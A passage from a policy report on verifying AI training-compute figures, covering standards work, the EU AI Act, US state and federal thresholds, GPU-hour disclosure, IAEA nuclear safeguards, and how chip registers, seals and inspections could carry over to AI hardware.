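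The third document is ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, or TR 42106. National bodies voted on the final draft between December 2025 and February 2026, and the listing last showed it as under publication. It examines whether benchmarking should be more demanding for some AI systems than others. The introduction contrasts a simple model that estimates people's income to choose advertisements with a large neural network that estimates it to decide on housing loans. Compute thresholds are also meant to match the burden to the risk, but ISO/IEC would grade systems by complexity and context of use. The draft mentions model size and training time only in passing, as criteria that developers use when building a model but don't report directly as measures of its correctness.

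### Energy reporting and other projects

Energy use is closely related to compute, and standards bodies have given it more attention. SC 42 has a technical report, TR 20226, on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. However, NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, puts energy in the second of three priority groups, for topics that need more scientific work before standardisation. The first group, for topics ready for standards now, includes terminology and transparency between companies. NIST doesn't list compute reporting among its examples for any group.

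Ahead of that scientific work, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. Developers who don't know it may estimate it from the computing resources they used. In the worked example, 8,000 chips drawing about 1,000 watts each for 33 days would use roughly 6.25 million kilowatt-hours. But an energy figure calculated this way can't be used to check the compute figure, because any error in the record of chips and hours would affect both figures. An independent check would require a reading from an electricity meter.

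The NIST presentation lists 15 international projects to which the agency contributes, nearly all in SC 42. They include terminology, synthetic data, incident reporting and adversarial testing, and none is about compute. Because the list covers only NIST's contributions, SC 42 or another standards body could still have a compute-reporting project.

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act. The request covers ten subjects, such as risk management and record-keeping, all for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. The US-based engineering association IEEE has a benchmarking standard for AI servers, IEEE 2937, which TR 17903 cites for its performance measures. IEEE's project on measuring the environmental impact of AI, P7100, is probably its closest work to compute reporting. None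 of these bodies has a visible project devoted to reporting training compute, though one may exist.

### What the EU requires

The laws that use compute thresholds differ in whether anyone in government receives the figure.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives the compute figure | Status in December 2026 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | The Commission; national authorities on request | In force | The Commission, by demanding documents or access |
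| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Nobody routinely | In force since January 2026 | The attorney general, through a lawsuit |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody routinely | Takes effect in January 2027 | The attorney general, through a lawsuit |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 | The Commerce Department, through follow-up questions |

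Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will, which can happen before the training run has finished. The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The developer may still argue that the model is too weak to pose systemic risk.

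Developers must also keep technical documentation, even for models below the threshold. Annex XI lists what it must include, such as the computing resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time and the energy consumption. Developers must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Businesses that build products on a model also have a right to some documentation, but the list in Annex XII of what they must receive doesn't include compute.

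The Model Documentation Form in the EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 has entries for the amount of computation used in training and for how the developer measured it. This is an advance on NIST's zero draft, which has no such form, although the developer still chooses the method within the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

Article 53(5) of the Act allows the Commission to adopt binding rules on how to measure and calculate the items in Annex XI, particularly compute and energy, without waiting for a standards body. The stated aim is documentation that is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission appears not to have used this power so far.

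To check the figure, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. The Act gives it these enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect information. The risk of a fine gives developers a good reason to be honest, but the Act doesn't provide for routine audits of compute.

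Access to the model would let the Commission count its parameters, but the finished model contains no record of how many tokens it processed or how much text the developer generated and threw away. To determine those amounts, officials would need the training logs and some reason to believe the logs were complete.

### State laws without a reporting duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish information such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The larger developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries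 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

None of these documents has to include training compute. Each developer decides for itself whether it meets the threshold, and one that concludes it's below has no reason under this law to contact anyone. California is therefore least likely to hear about models that their developers estimate to be just under the threshold, which are the ones where a check would be most useful.

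The statute's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data or repeated forward passes, and it sets no method of calculation or margin of error.

The legislature seems to have anticipated some of these problems. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates. It must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company could verify that a model falls under the definition and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them.

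New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model only if it passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, which would have dealt with part of the teacher-and-student problem. Amendments agreed at signing brought the act close to California's law, with a revenue test of $500 million. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but they will not have to report their compute.

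One advantage of cost as a measure is that companies already keep audited accounts. But the same training run becomes cheaper as chips improve, and a developer that owns its data centre has to decide how much of the building and equipment to charge to each model.

### The federal rule that never took effect

The United States came close to having a national reporting system. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training or planning to train the most powerful models. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

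The order also covered hardware, unlike the other laws in the table. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at 40% utilisation. With reports on both training runs and clusters, officials could at least have compared a company's declared training runs with the capacity of its clusters.

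In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and let officials send companies further questions, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal reporting requirement has replaced it.

Some members of Congress want much stronger powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers from deploying a model above the threshold unless they took part. They would have to hand over information about the model and its training on request. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first.

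Other proposals concern the research process more than the finished model. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published in October. It would give the federal government more information about how companies use AI to develop new models. A company could make rapid progress this way without any single training run looking unusual, so a FLOP threshold might not detect it.

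### GPU-hours as another unit

In November 2026, Dean and Thomas Larsen proposed that AI companies publicly disclose how many GPU-hours they use for each purpose. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The 33-day run in the worked example used 8,000 chips, so it took 6.25 million GPU-hours.

GPU-hours by purpose measure how a company uses its chips, rather than the compute used to train a particular model. The 8,000 chips in the example could supply about 70 million GPU-hours in a year, of which the declared run used 9%. A company that had to divide all 70 million among its activities would also have to account for the other 91%, including the experiments and abandoned runs that the Commission lets it ignore.

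GPU-hours are also easier to compare with physical evidence. An inspector who has counted the chips knows the maximum number of GPU-hours available, and the hours declared for each purpose can't add up to more than that. As with the hardware method, developers could keep a model's details secret, and nobody would have to agree on which operations to count.

But GPU-hours are a cruder unit than operations. An hour on an H100 represents about three times as many operations as an hour on an A100, so a disclosure would need to list the hours for each chip type separately or convert them to a common standard. Technical choices that make no difference to the model also change the total. If the developer in the example repeated every forward pass to save memory, the run would take 8.3 million GPU-hours instead of 6.25 million. Switching to 8-bit numbers might cut the 6.25 million by about half.

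The reported purposes of the compute would be the hardest part to verify. When a model attempts a task during reinforcement learning, the chips do much the same work as when it answers customers' questions. Generating synthetic training data looks similar. A company that wanted to understate its research could label some of it as serving customers without changing the total compute it reports.

GPU-hours and FLOP counts work best together, because GPU-hours put an upper limit on how much computing could have taken place and a FLOP count attributes part of it to a particular model. A developer that uses the hardware method has most of the information needed to report both, since that method requires the number of chips and the hours they ran.

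### What a usable standard would specify

A standard could avoid settling every dispute over what belongs in the total by requiring developers to report each kind of work on its own line. Each authority could then add up the lines its law covers. The table applies this approach to the worked example, combining the extra stages from earlier and assuming the developer keeps its synthetic data private.

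| Work | FLOP | EU systemic-risk threshold | California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining by the 6ND formula | 9 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Repeated forward passes to save memory | 3 × 10²⁴ | May be left out | Statute silent |
| Generating synthetic text, with rejected drafts | 2 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Statute silent |
| Reinforcement learning, with attempts | 2 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Total | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

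At this size, the uncertainty does not affect whether California's law applies. If every stage were eight times as large, though, the total under that law would be between 8.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.28 × 10²⁶, and the developer could not tell from the statute whether it was covered. If the developer reported each item on a separate line, officials could at least see which item determined coverage.

Each line needs a defined unit. The standard would have to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and specify whether integer operations count. It would also need a rule for the case in TR 17903 where a chip splits one calculation into several. The simplest choice is probably to count the operations in the model's design, because that number stays the same when the developer changes chips.

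The developer should then report the inputs as well as the result, because a reader who has only the total can't tell whether an error was deliberate. For the architecture method, the inputs are the number of active parameters and the number of tokens processed, counting repeated passes through the data. For the hardware method, they are the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, the number format and the utilisation, with a note on how the developer measured it.

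Developers may base the EU notification on a forecast, but their technical documentation must describe the actual model and be updated as it changes. A standard should therefore require a date, a model version and a label that separates forecasts from measurements. It should also state how much error is acceptable and what a developer must do when the margin of error includes a legal threshold, which the Commission's annex does not specify.

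Most of this could go into a profile of NIST's template or into binding rules under Article 53(5). Either would probably be faster than a new ISO/IEC project. Developers might publish only the total and the method, and give the details to regulators.

The evidence is harder to specify. Developers could keep job logs, cloud bills and electricity readings for a fixed period and let an outside auditor compare them with the declared figures. Auditors already do something similar for company accounts. But an auditor who sees only the records the developer provides could miss an undeclared second data centre, even if every field is complete and every calculation is correct.

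## How the IAEA checks that nuclear material has not been diverted

The IAEA calls its system of checks safeguards. Most of it is bookkeeping, which inspectors back up with seals, cameras and laboratory analysis. Inspectors have the same difficulty as someone auditing a compute figure, because both start from records that the inspected party wrote. They check those records on site and also look for signs of material that the records leave out.

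### What states agree to

Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control anywhere, solely to verify that it doesn't divert the material to nuclear explosives.

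The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines diversion under these agreements as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors do not have to find a weapon or prove that anyone meant to build one.

A comprehensive agreement also covers material that the state has failed to declare. The agency therefore tries to detect diversion of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. However, a state may take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion, once it has made an arrangement with the agency. Most procedures also don't apply until uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

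The nuclear-weapon states have looser agreements, under which the agency selects facilities from a list that each state offers. A few countries outside the treaty accept safeguards only on specified items.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it is not the minimum needed for a chain reaction. For uranium, the agency counts mainly the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Uranium is "highly enriched" when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

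The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
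| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They leave out transport and final assembly.

Conversion times help determine how often inspectors should check. In a 2025 report on Iran, the IAEA gave one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. That is longer than the conversion time for the metal or the oxide, so a fully prepared state could finish the weapon parts before the agency noticed. The goal makes more sense as a deterrent, since few states could be sure of preparing everything in secret.

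### A material balance, step by step

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into "material balance areas", where the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. The operator records each change, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time, the operator measures all the material in the area, and the state sends the IAEA the result with a list of every batch. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and take their own measurements.

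The calculation at the centre of this is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include any other increase, such as plutonium that a reactor produces, and shipments include losses such as radioactive decay and measured waste. Suppose a plant starts the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 48 kg. Its books say that 102 kg should remain, but the operator finds only 101.2 kg:

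100 + 50 − 48 − 101.2 = 0.8 kg

For items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies (or, in principle, AI chips), the recorded amount minus the amount found should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, even if it is only a clerical mistake. But plants that handle powders, liquids and gases rarely get exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks inside pipes and filters. The result can even be negative, which means the operator found more material than was recorded.

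The agency compares the 0.8 kg with the combined uncertainty of all the measurements. Suppose that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The agency typically treats a result within two or three standard deviations of zero as explainable by measurement error, and 0.8 kg is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero. It is also a tenth of a significant quantity. If the standard deviation were 0.2 kg, the same 0.8 kg would be four standard deviations from zero and would need an explanation, even though it would still be far too little for a weapon.

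Small losses can add up, so the agency also tracks their running total. A plant that lost 0.8 kg in each of ten periods would be missing 8 kg. If the measurement errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total would be about 1.6 kg. The missing 8 kg would then be easy to detect. But a badly calibrated scale is wrong in the same direction every time. If all the error were of that kind, the standard deviation would grow to 5 kg, and the loss could pass as measurement error. To catch such errors, inspectors can have the operator measure reference samples that the agency supplies.

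### When the books are false

The formula is no help if a plant removes plutonium and continues to list it as present. The operator's figures would still balance, so inspectors have to measure the containers themselves. They rarely have time to measure them all, and the IAEA uses this formula to decide how many to select:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, and D is the number that someone would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. β is the probability, accepted by the agency, that inspectors will select none of the emptied containers. In a store with 200 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four to get the significant quantity of 8 kg. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of selecting at least one of those four must check 88 containers. They need 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. The agency commonly uses all three levels.

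Taking a little material from each of many containers would leave more containers short, but each shortage might be too small for a quick radiation reading to detect. Inspectors therefore divide the containers they sample between quick checks and slower, more precise measurements.

A state might also replace missing fuel with dummies or borrow material from another plant for the inspection. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting several plants at once, so the state cannot present the same material twice.

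### Why large plants are hard

Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, are among the hardest to safeguard. The IAEA expects a relative error of about 1% in such a plant's plutonium balance, a figure based on operating experience from the 1970s. For uranium enrichment plants, the expected error is 0.2%.

At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A test set at two standard deviations would raise no alarm until the accounts showed 160 kg missing. If nothing had been taken, the test would still falsely signal a loss about 2.3% of the time. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only to 2.9%. It would reach 50% only if someone took 160 kg, enough for twenty weapons by the agency's measure.

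More frequent balances make sudden theft easier to detect. If the plant calculated a balance every month and the error stayed at 1%, the standard deviation would be about 6.7 kg, and a sudden loss of 20 kg would be three times that. But the operator would have to estimate how much plutonium was inside running equipment, and a slow theft could still be hard to distinguish from a persistent measurement error. So the agency can't rely on accountancy alone at these plants. INFCIRC/153 allows enough inspection for inspectors to be present continuously at sites with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

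### Seals, cameras and short notice

Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it to avoid measuring it again. The simpler seals are single-use, and each has its own number and markings, which make a substitute easier to recognise. Electronic seals monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable, record each opening and protect the record with cryptography. Inspectors have to examine the container as well as the seal, because someone could cut a hole in the back.

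Cameras and radiation sensors cover the periods when no inspector is present, and some send their data to the agency if the state agrees. A broken seal or a gap in the footage doesn't prove that anything is missing, since a worker may have broken the seal by accident. Inspectors have to measure the material again to find out.

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

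One method for fuel fabrication plants is to inspect them at short notice against records the operator has already submitted. Each day, the operator might send records of receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then arrive on a randomly chosen date and compare the latest entries with what is at the plant. Because the operator submits its figures before it knows which ones inspectors will check, it can't adjust them to match what they find.

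States keep some control over inspections. They can reject an inspector the agency proposes. During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in a plant, which protects commercial secrets but leaves parts of the plant that they don't see.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at the nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Better measurement of the declared material would not have revealed the programme, because its material was never in the accounts.

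The agency already had a legal duty to ensure that safeguards covered all the nuclear material in such a state, but in practice it had concentrated on declared facilities. In tracing how safeguards developed, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the period before 1991 as a separate stage.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency already had the power to carry out some of the measures, but others required states to grant it new powers, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

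A state that adopts the Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material, including its research on the fuel cycle, uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to see other parts of a nuclear site with two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection, and usually with 24 hours' notice otherwise. The state may limit what inspectors see to protect sensitive designs, as long as the inspectors can still resolve their question.

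Inspectors also collect environmental samples by wiping surfaces with very clean cloth. Laboratories can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that declares only low-enriched uranium would need an explanation, even if the operator had since removed the equipment. Because the particle could also have come from somewhere else, inspectors work in pairs, usually with only one person touching the cloth, and they can swipe their own hands and clothes before going in.

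The protocol is voluntary. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force in 2024. In the other 45, inspectors have weaker tools for finding a programme like Iraq's.

### The yearly conclusion about a state

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state with a safeguards agreement, using three kinds of information. The first is what the state reports. The second comes from the agency's own work, such as inspections, samples and material balances. The third is everything else, including satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments.

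The first two streams contain most of the information, but the agency gains a lot from comparing all three. For example, it matches the shipments one country reports with the receipts another reports. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) credits this overlap with making the system work. Krawec also describes the agency's database of public sources, which automatically collects news, research articles and company announcements twice a day. Analysts then check the entries for their assigned countries.

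A team for each state works out how the state could technically obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, such as by diverting used fuel and separating the plutonium at a secret plant. The team does not judge whether the state wants a weapon. The agency uses this analysis to decide which checks to carry out and how often.

The strongest finding the IAEA can make is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. It draws this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and only if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. States without the protocol can get only a narrower conclusion about the material they declared. According to a European Union (2026) statement to the IAEA's board, 75 states have received the broader conclusion and the IAEA is still evaluating another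 63.

The IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance, even when it draws the broader conclusion. A small enough secret programme might leave no trace in any of the three streams.

### What the agency has to work with

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states. It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These are the newest figures, from a video at the agency's safeguards symposium in November that Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) summarised.

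The year before, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages a little over two per location, although the agency concentrates on the sites with the most sensitive material. Cameras and seals have to cover most of the time between visits.

In a brochure from around 2021, the IAEA said its funding had not kept pace with demand. The amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards have continued to grow since then, but Xinhua's summary doesn't include staff or budget figures.

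### Losing access in Iran

All of these methods work only if inspectors and equipment can reach the material. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants in June 2025. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much remains, in what form or where. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but it has not checked the stockpile for almost eighteen months.

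Iran has declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but has never let inspectors in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential November report in which the agency raised this. The agency's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

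Iran says the attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted in IAEA, 2026). A state that has just been bombed has an understandable reason not to reveal where its most valuable material is. In 2025, the agency offered to discuss different arrangements that took account of Iran's security concerns, provided they remained consistent with Iran's safeguards agreement.

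The IAEA drew a conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 despite the war, but could not draw one for the previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, according to a statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026).

If inspectors return to the bombed sites, they will have to compare whatever they can measure with an estimate from before the worst of the damage. Some of the uranium may be under rubble or dispersed, so inspectors could not tell from a shortfall in the material balance alone whether any had been diverted.

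## Counting, sealing and inspecting AI chips on the IAEA model

The IAEA's main methods have fairly direct counterparts for AI chips. An inspectorate could keep a register of chips, compare it with what each data centre holds, seal the racks, send inspectors at short notice and search satellite images for undeclared data centres. No international body appears to do any of this yet, but researchers have worked out several of the methods in some detail. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them.

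### A register from factory to scrapyard

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of chip owners. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier, and each company that handled the chip would record the handover until it reached its final owner. That owner would have to report selling or damaging the chip. Shavit would exempt private individuals, as long as they hold only a small fraction of all the chips. The supply chain runs through several countries, so no single inspecting body could monitor all of it, and every government involved would have to trust the directory.

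*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes recording each chip's declared purpose. Customs officers would compare shipments with the register and seize undeclared chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes making the last registered holder responsible for a chip that disappears, which would give distributors a good reason to find out who their customers are.

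Inspectors use a register to check which chips they should find and where. A register alone is weak evidence because the chips' owners supply most of the entries. It is more useful when two parties report the same event separately, as when the IAEA compares one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. If a distributor reports selling 5,000 chips and the buyer registers 4,900, at least one of the records is wrong.

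Scrapping chips gives owners an easy way to cheat. An owner could report 500 working chips as broken, have them struck off the register and keep using them. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addresses this by treating broken chips as working until officials have supervised and certified their destruction (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

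### Items instead of kilograms

Suppose a data centre starts the quarter with 20,000 registered chips. It receives 1,500, ships 400 and destroys 100 under supervision. It should then have:

20,000 + 1,500 − 400 − 100 = 21,000

If inspectors find 20,990 chips instead of 21,000, the operator has to explain the missing ten. They are less than 0.05% of the stock, but a count of whole chips has no measurement error that could account for them. At a large plutonium plant, by comparison, measurement error could account for a shortfall of 80 kg in a year.

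The records can still be wrong for innocent reasons, such as a technician replacing a faulty chip and forgetting to update them. If 0.2% of the entries were out of date, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 45% chance of finding at least one discrepancy at a site that had diverted nothing. They would have to investigate each discrepancy, so poorly kept records would waste much of their time and give a dishonest operator an excuse for missing chips.

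### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that they pick a random sample by identifier and that the operator then give them access to those chips. If 1% of a large declared stock is missing, each random pick has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that all of 300 picks do so is:

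0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The inspectors would therefore find at least one gap about 95% of the time. The IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives almost the same answer, and the size of the stock hardly affects the result.

But the harm that missing chips can do depends on their number, not their share of the stock. The MIRI draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The table applies the IAEA's formula to those limits. The times are calculated for H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, the same assumptions Scher and colleagues use.

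| Declared chips | Missing chips | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 (1%) | 298 | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 300 | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 200 (0.02%) | 14,900 | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 17 (0.0017%) | 162,000 | Nearly 2 years |

If a chip inspectorate promised to detect a loss of 1% of a country's chips, the number that could go missing undetected would be much larger in a country with many chips than in one with few. The IAEA avoids this problem by setting its significant quantities in kilograms, and a chip inspectorate would similarly have to choose a number of chips. Belfield expects random audits to be enough because a frontier training run needs a great many chips. They would be enough to detect a loss of thousands, but sampling is a poor way to find a missing group of 17.

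Repeated visits help if the chips stay missing. With 0.1% of the stock gone, a single sample of 300 chips would have only a 26% chance of revealing the loss. Twelve monthly samples that size would raise the chance to 97%.

### What a sample can't find

This arithmetic assumes that a chip with the right serial number is the right chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an owner could strip the identifier from one chip and attach it to another, or present a replica with the correct markings. If inspectors recognised only half of such fakes, the chance that a sample of 300 would expose a 1% loss would fall from 95% to 78%. If they recognised none, even checking every chip would not expose the loss.

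The same paper proposes having owners send chips to inspectors, so that inspectors don't have to travel. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send in those chips at short notice. Trained staff at diplomatic or commercial posts would examine them, and the bureau could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. An owner who had sold a chip to a forbidden buyer would have to retrieve it quickly or produce a fake good enough to pass the examination. This method suits export controls better than a treaty between rivals, because a government is unlikely to send its military's chips to a foreign embassy.

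Chips sold before the register began are a bigger gap. Scher and colleagues would trace them through several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Suppose these records show that buyers in one country bought a million chips, and owners there declare 960,000. The other 40,000 might have been scrapped, exported without a record, spread among many small owners or installed in a secret data centre. Because nobody certified the scrapping of chips in those years, the national total could be quite uncertain even if the count at every declared site were exact.

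Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips still matter, even though new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. In the example, 40,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, however many new chips the country had registered since.

Random selection from a register also can't find a site that isn't in it. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

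### Sealed racks

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a rack, they could seal it and film the room, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material. Baker also suggests filming chips in storage and in transit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace, because making it proof against every attack is unrealistic. The IAEA's seals are also tamper-evident.

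Seals would be harder to use in a data centre than in a plutonium store, because technicians have to open the racks to replace faulty parts. A site with 20,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 2,500 servers. If each server had its own seal and 1% of them needed repairs each month, staff would break 25 seals a month for legitimate reasons. Inspectors would then have to use the camera footage or recount the chips to check that nothing else had left the building.

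A more basic difference is that an intact seal on a container of plutonium shows that nobody has used the plutonium, but a seal on a rack of AI chips can't also show that the chips are idle. The sealed rack is still connected to power and a network, so its owner can train a forbidden model on it without touching the seal.

### Visits at short notice

The operator would have to submit its figures before learning of a visit, as fuel plants do through the IAEA's electronic mailbox. The MIRI draft requires an update only every 90 days, which could let an operator blame discrepancies on recent changes. But it also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, so a large unreported movement would be hard to explain.

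Inspectors would have to do more than look for the serial numbers on their list. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is mainly about chips with built-in hardware to enforce rules, describes what inspectors would check on random visits. At data centres, they would look for unregistered clusters. They would check that registered owners still controlled their chips and had not joined ordinary chips into a powerful unregistered cluster. They would also visit chip factories to check that the production lines were not making unregistered chips.

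For suspected secret sites, Scher and colleagues propose "challenge inspections". The country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search vehicles leaving it. Emptying a site of 10,000 chips in that time would mean moving 1,250 eight-chip servers under observation. A 24-chip cluster would be only three servers, which someone could drive away before the surveillance started.

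### Searching from outside

Inspectors need a reason to suspect a site before they can ask to see it. Large data centres use a lot of power, give off a lot of heat and need substations and transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues say an H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and 16 draw about 11 kilowatts. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

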